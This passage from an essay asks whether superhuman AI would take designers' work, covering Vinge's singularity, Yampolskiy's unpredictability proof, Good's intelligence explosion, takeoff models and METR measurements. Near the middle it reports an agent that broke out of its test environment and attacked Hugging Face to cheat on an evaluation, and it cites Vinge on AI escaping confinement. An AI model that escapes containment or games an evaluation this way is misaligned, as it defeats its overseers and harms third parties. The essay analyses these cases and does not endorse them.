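Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give much the same reply in *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that it may be hard to say which of two siblings is smarter if one is better at composing music and the other at writing novels, but that it is silly to insist they are equally smart if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand. They add that nobody needs to rank ChatGPT, humans and fruit flies exactly to see that AI is improving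 at an ever wider range of skills.

Their sibling still wins at one thing, though, so their position is weaker than C's. Suppose that C scored only 65 at settling disputes, five points below B. If the other three tasks shared the remaining weight equally, B would come out ahead only when disputes made up more than 87% of the total. Most ways of averaging would still make C look far superior. But a person can specialise in settling disputes, which makes that one task their whole job. Premise 4 therefore needs the word "every", because an average can make an AI look almost unbeatable even when people still do something better.

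No agent can lead on every task. Leike and Hutter also proved that across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. For any agent, there is an environment that rewards what it does and penalizes anything else. For example, a person will always beat a calculator at a game that rewards wrong sums, but no one will hire people to play it. Premise 4 therefore only makes sense as a claim about a limited list of tasks, such as those people will pay for, and the theorem does not rule it out for such a list.

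A single AI system also doesn't have to do everything. Kelly compares AI with industrial machines, which as a class beat people at running, lifting and precise cutting, although no single machine beats an average person at everything. But an employer can buy several machines. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) looks at combining language models with different strengths to even out their weaknesses, and notes that most multi-model systems use copies of one model, which share its biases. If one AI draws the screens and another handles the interviews, the human competes with the better of the two on each task. A person or an AI still has to divide up the work, which is the directing job the designer hopes to do.

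### How uneven AI still is

Late in 2026, AI is still more like A than like C, though its weak points are not always where people expect them. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) estimated the abilities of six AI systems from 19,535 test items. Two language models rated how much each item demanded of abilities such as memory, planning and social understanding, and a statistical model then estimated the level of demand at which each system began to fail. The systems did well on factual knowledge, language and social cognition, and worse on planning actions, reasoning about how to reach a goal, and object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight). The differences between abilities were larger than the differences between model families.

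The strong result for social cognition may worry designers, who often hear that dealing with people is the part of their job that is safe from AI. But the result comes from test questions, such as who believes what in a story, and a meeting with an angry client demands more than answering these. Prunty and colleagues also did not test people on the same items, so their profiles show where AI's abilities are uneven but not where AI is ahead of humans. None of the items made the highest level of demand on any ability.

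In the same study, researchers asked 410 employees in six fields, from warehousing to programming, to imagine building a robot helper for their main activities and to weight the five abilities it would need most by dividing 100 points among them. The answers were fairly similar across activities. If this holds more widely, the choice of weights may make less difference to real jobs than the example of Model X and Model Y suggests, because most jobs draw on much the same core abilities.

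The contrast is sharpest in physical work. AI has constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) still lists household tasks among those where humans have the advantage over robots. The other three human advantages in its comparison rest on results from 2023 to 2025, and the paper reports that AI has since improved on at least one of them. Lists of what only humans can do go out of date quickly. Robots' weakness at physical tasks may give a designer of kitchen appliances some protection, since someone has to handle the prototypes, but it gives a designer of mobile apps very little.

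Uneven progress also makes it hard to tell how close AI is to surpassing humans in every domain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a system ahead of humans in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose to avoid a single score by tracking ten mental faculties separately and reporting what percentage of a sample of adults a system beats on each. They say that good tests are still scarce for several faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. Even a system that beat 99% of the sample on all ten might lose to the specialists a client would hire, because a sample of ordinary adults would include few of them.

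### Whether better equipment counts as intelligence

Some critics accept that AI will outperform people but deny that this would make it more intelligent. In their view, it would think in the same basic ways as people but with more memory, speed and copies, much as a crane does the same kind of work as a docker but lifts more. The machine advantages that DeepMind lists fit this description fairly well.

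Legg and Hutter reject the distinction, arguing that people do not normally judge intelligence relative to the resources behind it. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it the more intelligent of the two just because its brain was smaller. By the same reasoning, needing a whole data centre to design well would not make an AI a less intelligent designer. Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing AI systems together with their built-in tools, partly because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They admit that this has an odd consequence, like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

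Whether AI is called more intelligent than humans makes no difference to someone who is losing work to it. An employer replaces dockers with a crane because it moves more cargo, whether the crane is considered stronger or merely better equipped.

The distinction matters for what people can do about an AI's advantages. They can use some of the equipment themselves, as accountants use spreadsheets, and the relevant comparison is then between a person with AI and the AI alone. Other advantages are harder to share. A designer can use an AI's memory by looking things up, but cannot think a thousand times faster or send copies to a thousand meetings. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor draw a related distinction between capability and power. Deutsch argues that if a superintelligence were only a better-equipped thinker of a familiar kind, people could in principle come to understand its reasoning.

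## Whether a greater intelligence is unpredictable

Deutsch's argument is about what people could understand if they had enough time. Premise 3 of the intelligence-gap argument is about foresight, and people often fail to foresee things that they understand afterwards, such as the ending of a detective story. If nobody could foresee anything about a world with superintelligence, the designer could not plan beyond the day it arrived. But the friend's advice would also be in doubt, because it is a forecast too.

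### The wall that science-fiction writers met

Vernor Vinge ran into the problem as a fiction writer. In 1966 he published a story about a chimpanzee with human-level intelligence. The natural sequel was a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, but he never wrote it. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, reprints his account of sending something similar to the editor John Campbell, whose rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

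Vinge (1993) generalized this difficulty in *Technological Singularity*. He wrote that science-fiction writers who extrapolated technology carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years away, but now it seemed to start soon. Vinge called the moment when people reach this wall the Singularity. It comes when something more intelligent than humans takes over the work of making progress, and the old ways of modelling the future stop working.

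He supports this mainly by comparison with evolution. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each change by whether real animals survive. Humans can test ideas in their heads, which Vinge thought lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. Machines would run such simulations much faster still, so he expected a change as radical as the one that separated humans from other animals.

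A machine that was only faster than people would still be somewhat predictable. If it did in a week what a committee of engineers would do in a century, people could make some reasonable guesses about the outcome from what engineers tend to do. Vinge recognized this and distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running fast, from "strong superhumanity", which would think in some profoundly different way. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. The argument for unpredictability depends on strong superhumanity, and he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what that would be like.

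Vinge was much more definite about the date. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named the years because a friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising it within thirty years for the past thirty years. Vinge (2010) kept the same dates but thought people knew no more than before about what the world would be like afterwards. At the end of 2026, four years of the forecast period remain.

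Campbell may well have been right about the story, but novelists need to know more than forecasters do. A novelist has to write down what the superhuman character thinks and says, which means inventing ideas that only such a character could have. A forecaster may only need to say whether the character will get rich. Forecasters could therefore predict something about a superhuman character even if novelists can't write one.

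### How much the event horizon hides

Yudkowsky (2007) gave Vinge's idea the name "Event Horizon", after the boundary around a black hole. Light that crosses the boundary cannot come back, so nobody outside can see what happens within. In *Event Horizon Thesis*, steven0461 writes that people likewise cannot see past the arrival of superintelligence.

The strong reading of this is that people can know nothing about what comes afterwards. The weak reading is that they can know something, but not the details, and less than they knew before earlier inventions. Yudkowsky similarly distinguishes a core claim, that the future will be weirder than most science fiction, from a strong claim, that it is "absolutely unpredictable". The image fits the weak reading better, because astronomers can measure a black hole's mass from outside and predict how nearby stars will orbit it.

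Vinge went back and forth between a strong and a mild form of the claim. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, preserved in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In 1998 he answered comments that the economist Robin Hanson had collected in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. There he said that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. He thought this mild form was still very credible, but confessed that his intuition continued to favour the strong one. In *Singularity*, a follow-up message to a mailing list, Hanson (1998) concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", which was a little generous given that confession. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) described the future only as less knowable and predictable than before.

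Hanson had also complained that the word "unknowable" was a mental block that stopped clever people from thinking past a certain point. Vinge replied that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that if the change came gradually, such speculation would be a matter of life and death. His reply only makes sense on the weak reading, because lives can't depend on the quality of people's guesses if no guess is better than any other.

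More recent uses of the phrase are even further from its original meaning. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from June 2025, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, writes that humanity is "past the event horizon" and then makes a long series of forecasts. He says that robots may do tasks in the real world in 2027, that whole classes of jobs will go away, and that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes. He evidently means that rapid progress has started, since he could not make these forecasts if he thought the future was unpredictable.

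### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tried to settle the matter with a proof. His claim is that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do to achieve its goals, even if they know what the goals are. He assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence.
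2. That person could then make the same decisions, by predicting each one and copying it.
3. Anyone who makes the same decisions as a superintelligence is as intelligent as it is.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than any person.
5. So no person can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence.

Yampolskiy's conclusion that people cannot predict every decision of a greater intelligence means only that they will get at least one wrong. Suppose a good club player can guess four out of five of a chess program's moves. The chance of guessing all forty of its moves in a game is 0.8^40, or about 1 in 7,500. The player would almost always fail Yampolskiy's test, despite usually being right about the next move. Yampolskiy accepts that people could still do better than random guessing.

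Some of a superintelligence's decisions would be easy for anyone to predict. If it wanted to give the right answer, it would say that two and two make four. More generally, according to LessWrong, people may already know the best way to play in a very simple and closed setting, such as noughts and crosses, and then no machine can surprise them by playing better. Most design work is not this simple, but parts of it come close, such as choosing a text colour that people can read on a white background.

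Step 2 also leaves out tools. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the reference site Arbital, says that programmers who build a superhuman chess program give up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid". With a second copy of the program, they could often give it the same position and read off the move, without being any good at chess. Yampolskiy has in mind a person predicting unaided, so this doesn't refute him. But developers do have copies of their systems and can test a decision on a copy before the real system makes it. The test helps only as far as it resembles the real situation, and a capable system may notice the difference.

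Being hard to predict is not a sign of intelligence, since a roulette wheel is hard to predict too. Yampolskiy quotes the observation that an AI less competent than people could still surprise them, because it looks for solutions where humans have trouble searching. If a designer can't guess what an image generator will produce next, that doesn't show which of them is the better designer.

People often don't have to predict an answer if they can check it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while with pencil and paper, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 × 97 works. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, similarly proposed confining superhuman machines and examining what they produced before using it. Vinge thought confinement would not work. A mind running a million times faster than its keepers could spend a year planning its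 escape in about half a minute of their time.

Checking also requires people to know what to look for. Yampolskiy quotes a description of systems that win with options people did not imagine, could not invent and "wouldn't understand even if we caught a glimpse of them". Human psychology is one of the areas where researchers most expect such surprises, because it is complicated and people only partly understand it. This is a problem for designers, because much of their work is applied psychology. A screen that exploited some unknown quirk of human attention could do well in every test anyone thought to run and still harm its users.

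### Predicting the winner but not the moves

LessWrong uses the term Vingean uncertainty for an odd state that people get into when they think about a very capable agent. The more capable it is, the less sure they are of its exact actions and the surer they are of the final outcome. Chess is the standard example, partly because chess players have a formula for it. The Elo rating system gives every player a number, and the expected score of the stronger player is

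$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

where D is the stronger player's lead in rating points, a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If D is 800, the exponent is −2, so E is 1 divided by 1.01, or about 0.99. In a hundred games the weaker player can expect to score about one point, from a single win or a pair of draws. Yet the weaker player can't list the moves that will bring this about. Someone who could list them all could also play them, and would not be 800 points behind.

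The outcome is this predictable only if the gap is wide. With a lead of 200 points, the stronger player's expected score is 0.76, so the weaker player still gets nearly a quarter of the points. *Chess and Informatics* reports that Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. Under the formula, that is the expected share of points for a player only about 58 rating points ahead. Six games are too few to measure anyone's rating, but the result was not certain even for a machine that could beat the world champion. If AI overtakes designers by a small margin at first, there will probably be a period in which each sometimes does better.

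LessWrong uses an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue to show what is strange about this state. Before each move, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to play each legal option, perhaps giving each of the 20 possible opening moves 5%. RandomBlue then picks a move at random, using your percentages. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and think you would have a good chance of beating RandomBlue. You can hold both views because you can't calculate all the ways the game might continue.

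A surprising move also means something different depending on which program made it. If RandomBlue makes a move that looks terrible, it probably is terrible, and you will win sooner than you thought. If Deep Blue makes the same move, you have probably missed something, because Deep Blue chooses whichever move it rates highest. People who work with a much better designer learn to assume that they have missed something when a layout looks wrong. They are right to assume this only if the designer is trying to give them what they want.

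Chess is also a favorable example for the theory, because a strong player has a great deal of control over how the game ends. In other settings nobody has that control. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball, where any uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks themselves. Even a superintelligence could not predict the thirteenth bounce, so knowing that it wanted to win a bet on the pinball would not tell you that it would win. Whether a new app catches on may depend partly on accidents of this kind. An AI designer would then have some flops, but an employer would only care whether it had fewer than a human.

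### Laws, markets and the creators' values

Nick Bostrom was one of the thirteen people who commented on Vinge's idea in 1998, and Yampolskiy quotes his reply at length. Bostrom doubted that the future after superintelligence would be unpredictable. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent systems competed, he thought economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. His most ambitious suggestion was to base predictions on values. People will create the first superintelligence, so they may be able to influence its values, and it would have the power to make the world fit them. A forecaster could therefore list the values its most influential creators are likely to hold, and predict that the world would settle into one of a fairly small number of states.

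This last forecast depends on the creators' ability to give a machine the values they intend, and Bostrom allowed that they might make a serious mistake. Even if everyone knew that a superintelligence would maximise pleasure, they might not be able to work out what sort of universe contains the most pleasure, let alone whether anyone in it would design ticket machines.

The point about competition is more useful for a question about jobs. If two airlines compete on price and an AI can design a booking page for a hundredth of what people charge, both airlines have a reason to use it, and nobody needs to know how it does the work. This economic forecast doesn't follow from the machine's intelligence alone.

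The physicist Michael Nielsen (not Jakob Nielsen, the usability consultant) replied that a prediction doesn't have to be certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. A prediction is useful if there is good reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. By that standard, the strong reading is very hard to defend, since it would have to treat every possible future as equally likely.

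Nielsen added that forecasters can use the laws of physics to rule out at least some possibilities. For example, nothing known suggests that a superintelligence could send a signal faster than light. Vinge had once suggested that any goal people could state and objectively measure might be attainable after the Singularity, but he agreed that Nielsen had given good examples of unattainable ones.

But some supposed limits are better supported than others. Writers on Arbital, whom Yampolskiy quotes, are confident that no agent could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, because people have observed chemistry very precisely and know the underlying physics. The supposed limit on 3SUM, which Claude broke in 2026, rested only on past human failure, which is weak evidence about what a more capable system can do.

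Physics rules out very little that a designer would care about. No law of nature stops a machine from interviewing users or working out why a client is unhappy. Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about the future of social, political and economic institutions, which he noted are hard to forecast even without superintelligence.

Hal Finney (1998), a programmer who joined the same debate, defended a more modest kind of forecasting. He wrote that people might be like ants compared with a superintelligence, but that even ants successfully predict some things about humans. Ants that return every evening to the crumbs under a kitchen table predict human meals fairly well, although Conitzer's ants could not have predicted a farm for anteaters.

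### Whether the argument undermines itself

Anyone who holds the strong reading has to give up the claim about jobs. Yudkowsky similarly argued in 2007 that the strong versions of popular ideas about the Singularity tend to contradict one another. For example, someone who extends current computing trends to 2099 is claiming to know things that the Event Horizon school says nobody can know.

The strong reading also gives the designer no reason to change course. If nobody can say anything about life after superintelligence, nobody can say that a designer will be worse off in it than a plumber or someone who stopped working in 2026. The designer can then compare careers only by how they turn out before superintelligence arrives, and on that basis learning the tools may be a good plan. The strong reading equally rules out the claim that designers will be fine.

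Vinge avoids this contradiction, although his essay describing the opaque wall also says that predictions of "true technological unemployment" will finally come true. He placed the unemployment in the years leading up to the Singularity, as automation replaced higher and higher-level jobs. In 1998 he still listed lasting unemployment among the symptoms that would show the Singularity was on its way. His forecast therefore rests on ordinary reasoning about automation, not on the unpredictability of a greater intelligence.

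The friend could answer better, much as Dickens does, by dropping the strong reading and appealing to Vingean uncertainty. "AI will replace designers" is a prediction about a result, and the friend can make it without knowing what the AI's designs would look like. Yampolskiy's proof does not rule out such a prediction.

This answer also needs a premise about goals. In chess the rules define winning, and Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win because they had written the criterion by which it chose its moves. An AI's ability alone is not enough to predict what it will do. To predict that designers will lose their work, the friend also has to assume that the AI, or whoever controls it, will aim to get that work done without them. If a superintelligence aimed to keep every designer in paid work, it would very probably succeed, just as Deep Blue would very probably beat a beginner.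 Or it might take no interest in human business at all. Vinge wondered whether superintelligences would rather live on the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster, though he worried that second- and third-rate ones might stay behind with us.

One response is that people can predict some of an agent's behaviour without knowing its goals. In an example from LessWrong, we find a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables were there to carry energy efficiently, even without knowing what the energy was for, because energy is useful for almost any purpose. Yampolskiy goes further and holds that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same intermediate goals. This may be a good reason to expect a superintelligence to gather energy and computers, but not to expect it to design interfaces. If it gathered these resources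 with no regard for people, it would cause them worse problems than unemployment.

The premise about goals is much more likely to hold for AI systems that do as people tell them. An airline that rents an AI to design its booking page will tell it what the page is for, and may well be renting it to save on designers. The forecast that designers will lose work is therefore more secure if the AI is obedient and moderately better than people than if it is an independent superintelligence. The friend's argument suggests the reverse, because it relies on the machine being far more intelligent than we are.

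Even with obedient systems, knowing the task is not quite the same as knowing the goal. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* says that a beginner cannot imagine every move a strong chess program might make, but does know that it won't reach out and upset the board. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports a somewhat similar breach in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. In July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its closed testing environment, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, in order to cheat on an internal evaluation. Altman and Musk both said that month that the singularity had arrived. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, replied that the agent had set no goals of its own. It was still trying to complete a task that humans had given it, and OpenAI was able to shut it down.

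Jackson is right that the agent was still working on its assigned task, but the researchers knew the task and still did not anticipate what the agent would do to complete it. They wanted to find out how capable the models were, while the agent pursued a good result on the evaluation. The same could happen with a design brief. An AI told to increase the number of customers who complete a purchase might produce a page that is very hard to leave. Purchases would predictably rise, but the company would have to decide whether such a page was really what it had asked for.

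## Whether AI would pass human level quickly

An obedient AI that was only moderately better than people could already take work from designers, so it matters how long AI would stay near human level. In chess it stayed there for about thirty years, from 1967, when the program Mac Hack first beat a person in a tournament, to 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion. If AI took that long to get from average to excellent at design, a designer could finish a career in the meantime, design schools could change their courses, and studios could reorganise gradually as staff retired. If it took eighteen months, a designer who trained to direct AI might find that training out of date before earning back the course fees.

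Premise 2 says that AI would pass human level quickly. The classic argument for it is I. J. Good's, from 1965.

### Good's argument

Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He reasoned as follows:

1. Suppose people build an ultraintelligent machine.
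2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the 20th century.

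Step 4 does not follow from step 3. A machine could design better machines than any one person can and still be unable to improve on itself, particularly if thousands of engineers built it. Its owners could narrow the gap between one machine and thousands of engineers by running thousands of copies, one of the advantages on DeepMind's list.

Even if every machine can design a better one, progress may be limited or slow. Suppose the first machine scores 100, the second 150 and the third 175, with each gain half the size of the one before. The machines would keep improving forever but never reach 200. The gains could also stay large but each take longer to find than the last. Good gave no reason to rule out either possibility, and doing so requires some assumption about how much research AI can do and how hard the next improvement is to find.

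### When a feedback loop speeds up

A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work AI does on a fixed set of computers. If AI does all the research, then research effort grows in proportion to A, and

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c \, A^{1-b} \, A^{k}$$

- dA/dt is the speed at which the software improves, and c is a constant that sets the time scale.
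- k is the return to research effort. A higher k means that extra effort brings more extra progress.
- b is how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 0, a fixed effort raises A by the same percentage every year. If b is 1, a fixed effort adds the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c·A^(k−b). If k is larger than b, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If k is smaller, it falls, even though AI is improving AI the whole time. Each doubling of A takes 2^(b−k) times as long as the one before.

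The table sets b at 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings multiply A by about a thousand.

| | k = 0.8 | k = 1 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 1.15 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 20 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |
| Time for the next ten | 81 years | 10 years | 1.4 years |

At k = 1.2 the doublings get shorter so fast that infinitely many of them would fit into 7.7 years. No real system can do that, so the model must eventually stop applying. But a small difference in k separates slow progress over a century from an explosion, and that difference would be hard to see in the first few years. The first three doublings take about 42 months at k = 0.8 and 32 months at k = 1.2.

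### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect accelerating growth to last. The hypothesis requires growth to continue until machines are far beyond people, so a short burst would not be enough. Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that the available evidence points against it.

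His best-known reason is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Under the model, this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip rose about a millionfold. If an 18-fold increase in effort was enough to offset the growing difficulty of a millionfold improvement, and k is 1, then b is only about 0.2. If the chips had done the research themselves, effort would also have risen a millionfold, and progress would have accelerated sharply. So an explosion is possible even if ideas get harder to find, as long as AI gets better at finding them at least as fast.

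The best estimates for AI software leave both outcomes open. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought put the ratio of k to b between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. An explosion needs a ratio above 1. The median is above that threshold, but a good part of the range is below it, and the range is based on judgment as much as on measurement.

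Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. Whether the gains count as linear depends on the units. Under the Elo formula, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten, so a program that gains 100 points a year is improving linearly in points and exponentially in odds. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that improvement in AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which one more degree always means the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, neither "exponential progress" nor "progress is levelling off" has a definite meaning. The model avoids this problem by measuring A in computing saved, but that leaves open how much better at design an AI becomes when A doubles.

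Thorstad's argument about limits is stronger. Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained explosive growth is a strong assumption, and that growth in finite systems usually flattens into an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows where the flattening would start. Even if an explosion ended after ten doublings, it would have made the software about a thousand times as efficient.

### Ideas without chips

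The model also leaves out experiments. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and software cannot copy chips. Suppose that labour and computing power matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of their product. If AI multiplies the labour by a hundred while the supply of chips stays the same, effort rises only tenfold. In the model this halves k, so a k of 1.2 becomes 0.6 and each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the last.

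On a stricter view, extra labour cannot make up for missing experiments at all. A bakery with one oven can't bake more bread by hiring a hundred bakers. Any work that AI leaves to people limits progress in the same way. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, the researcher gets at most twice as much done.

Companies buy more chips every year, so the supply isn't fixed. But new chip factories take years to build, and a loop of AI self-improvement that depended on them could not run as fast as one that needed only software changes.

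### Four pathways and what could block them

Self-improvement is only one of the four pathways to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe. Developers could also scale up current kinds of systems with more chips and data, find a new kind of system, or connect many AGIs into a collective that outperforms its members, as a company outperforms its employees. Several of these could happen at once, so an obstacle to one might not delay the others.

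AI could pass human level quickly even without an intelligence explosion, which matters for premise 2. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, it will reach a thousand times today's level by about the end of the decade, with ordinary investment paying for much of that growth. It is uncertain how much this would increase AI's capability. Genewein and colleagues allow for anything from linear to exponential growth.

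*Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) lists the main frictions that the DeepMind report discusses. Developers could run out of good training data or money. The current kind of AI system may have limits, and research may bring diminishing returns. A model that learns by imitating people may not get beyond human concepts, and one that has to test its ideas in the physical world must wait for the results. Governments or companies could also slow development on purpose.

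The shortage of data shows how much these frictions can vary from one field to another. Genewein and colleagues think AI may get past it fairly smoothly by learning from its own activity, in simulations and in the real world. Ding and Wang reply that a model can generate text forever but needs some outside check on whether the text is true. Both can be right, depending on the field. A model can set itself exercises in mathematics because the software Lean can check its proofs. No program can reliably judge the design of a ticket machine, so a model learning to design one would need to test it on real commuters, and could learn only as fast as they used it. Ding and Wang propose training AI on commercial platforms, where whether a payment clears provides an outside check. They work for Alibaba, which runs such platforms, but their point about checking doesn't depend on that.

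They also calculate how small failures compound over long tasks. If an AI buying parts for a factory must complete six steps, from finding suppliers to confirming delivery, and each step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole purchase succeeds only 53% of the time. At 80% per step, it succeeds 26% of the time. Retrying helps but takes time, so an AI can be superhuman at every step and still be slow to take over the whole job.

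Genewein and colleagues leave open whether the frictions will be large or negligible, but they doubt that AGI would transform society in a single step. They think a series of transformations across science and technology may be more likely. The designer would then have no single date to plan around. AI might take over interface drawing in one year and user interviews in another, with a breakthrough in robotics some time later. Each change would be easier to cope with than a single jump, but the designer might have to retrain several times, with no guarantee of enough time between changes to do so.

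### Longer tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can do. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. At that pace, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months.

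A model with a time horizon of 27 hours fails half of the tasks that take a human 27 hours. A studio would not keep a designer who failed that often, so the figure does not mean that the model can replace a person for 27 hours. It also does not measure how long the AI runs.

Some doublings in task length are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length. This undermines some of the early progress on the chart more than the recent progress, which is at much greater lengths.

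The choice of tasks is a bigger problem for the designer's question. Research group Epoch AI also found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but mainly in programming and mathematics. A computer can check the answers in both, which makes it easier to train AI by rewarding correct ones. METR has begun to include tasks that take judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Devising a good test is more like most design work than fixing a bug, because somebody first has to decide what is worth finding out.

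In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares such charts with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own research work. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed with the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. In one comparison, the estimate is 26.7 hours, while OpenAI observed about 12 minutes.

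Part of this gap arises because the estimates convert a general benchmark score into a task length that METR did not measure directly. Real requests are also vaguer than test questions, and some may be impossible for anyone. Even so, a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If the time horizon for real work also doubled every 3.6 months, it would stay about a year and a half behind the benchmark estimates. But Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October 2026. If that continues, AI's time horizon for office work will fall further behind the charts, and the designer will have more time than the charts suggest.

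### Faster progress at Anthropic

Task lengths measure how fast AI is improving, but not whether AI is causing the improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studies this feedback loop. A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

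Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's analysis of Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the benchmarks than its competitors' are.

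METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looks only at public models could see one large jump in 2026 and otherwise the same rate as before. Unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

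Anthropic's own announcement is about something slightly different, a threshold in its safety policy for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if automated research is a plausible cause. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its general pace and the models it expected to build, not on the performance of its existing models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a document from the day before says Anthropic does not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it calls this uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading.

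Anthropic's expectation is weaker evidence than an observation would be, though the company has data that nobody else has seen. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is, if anything, less cautious, and finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold in July.

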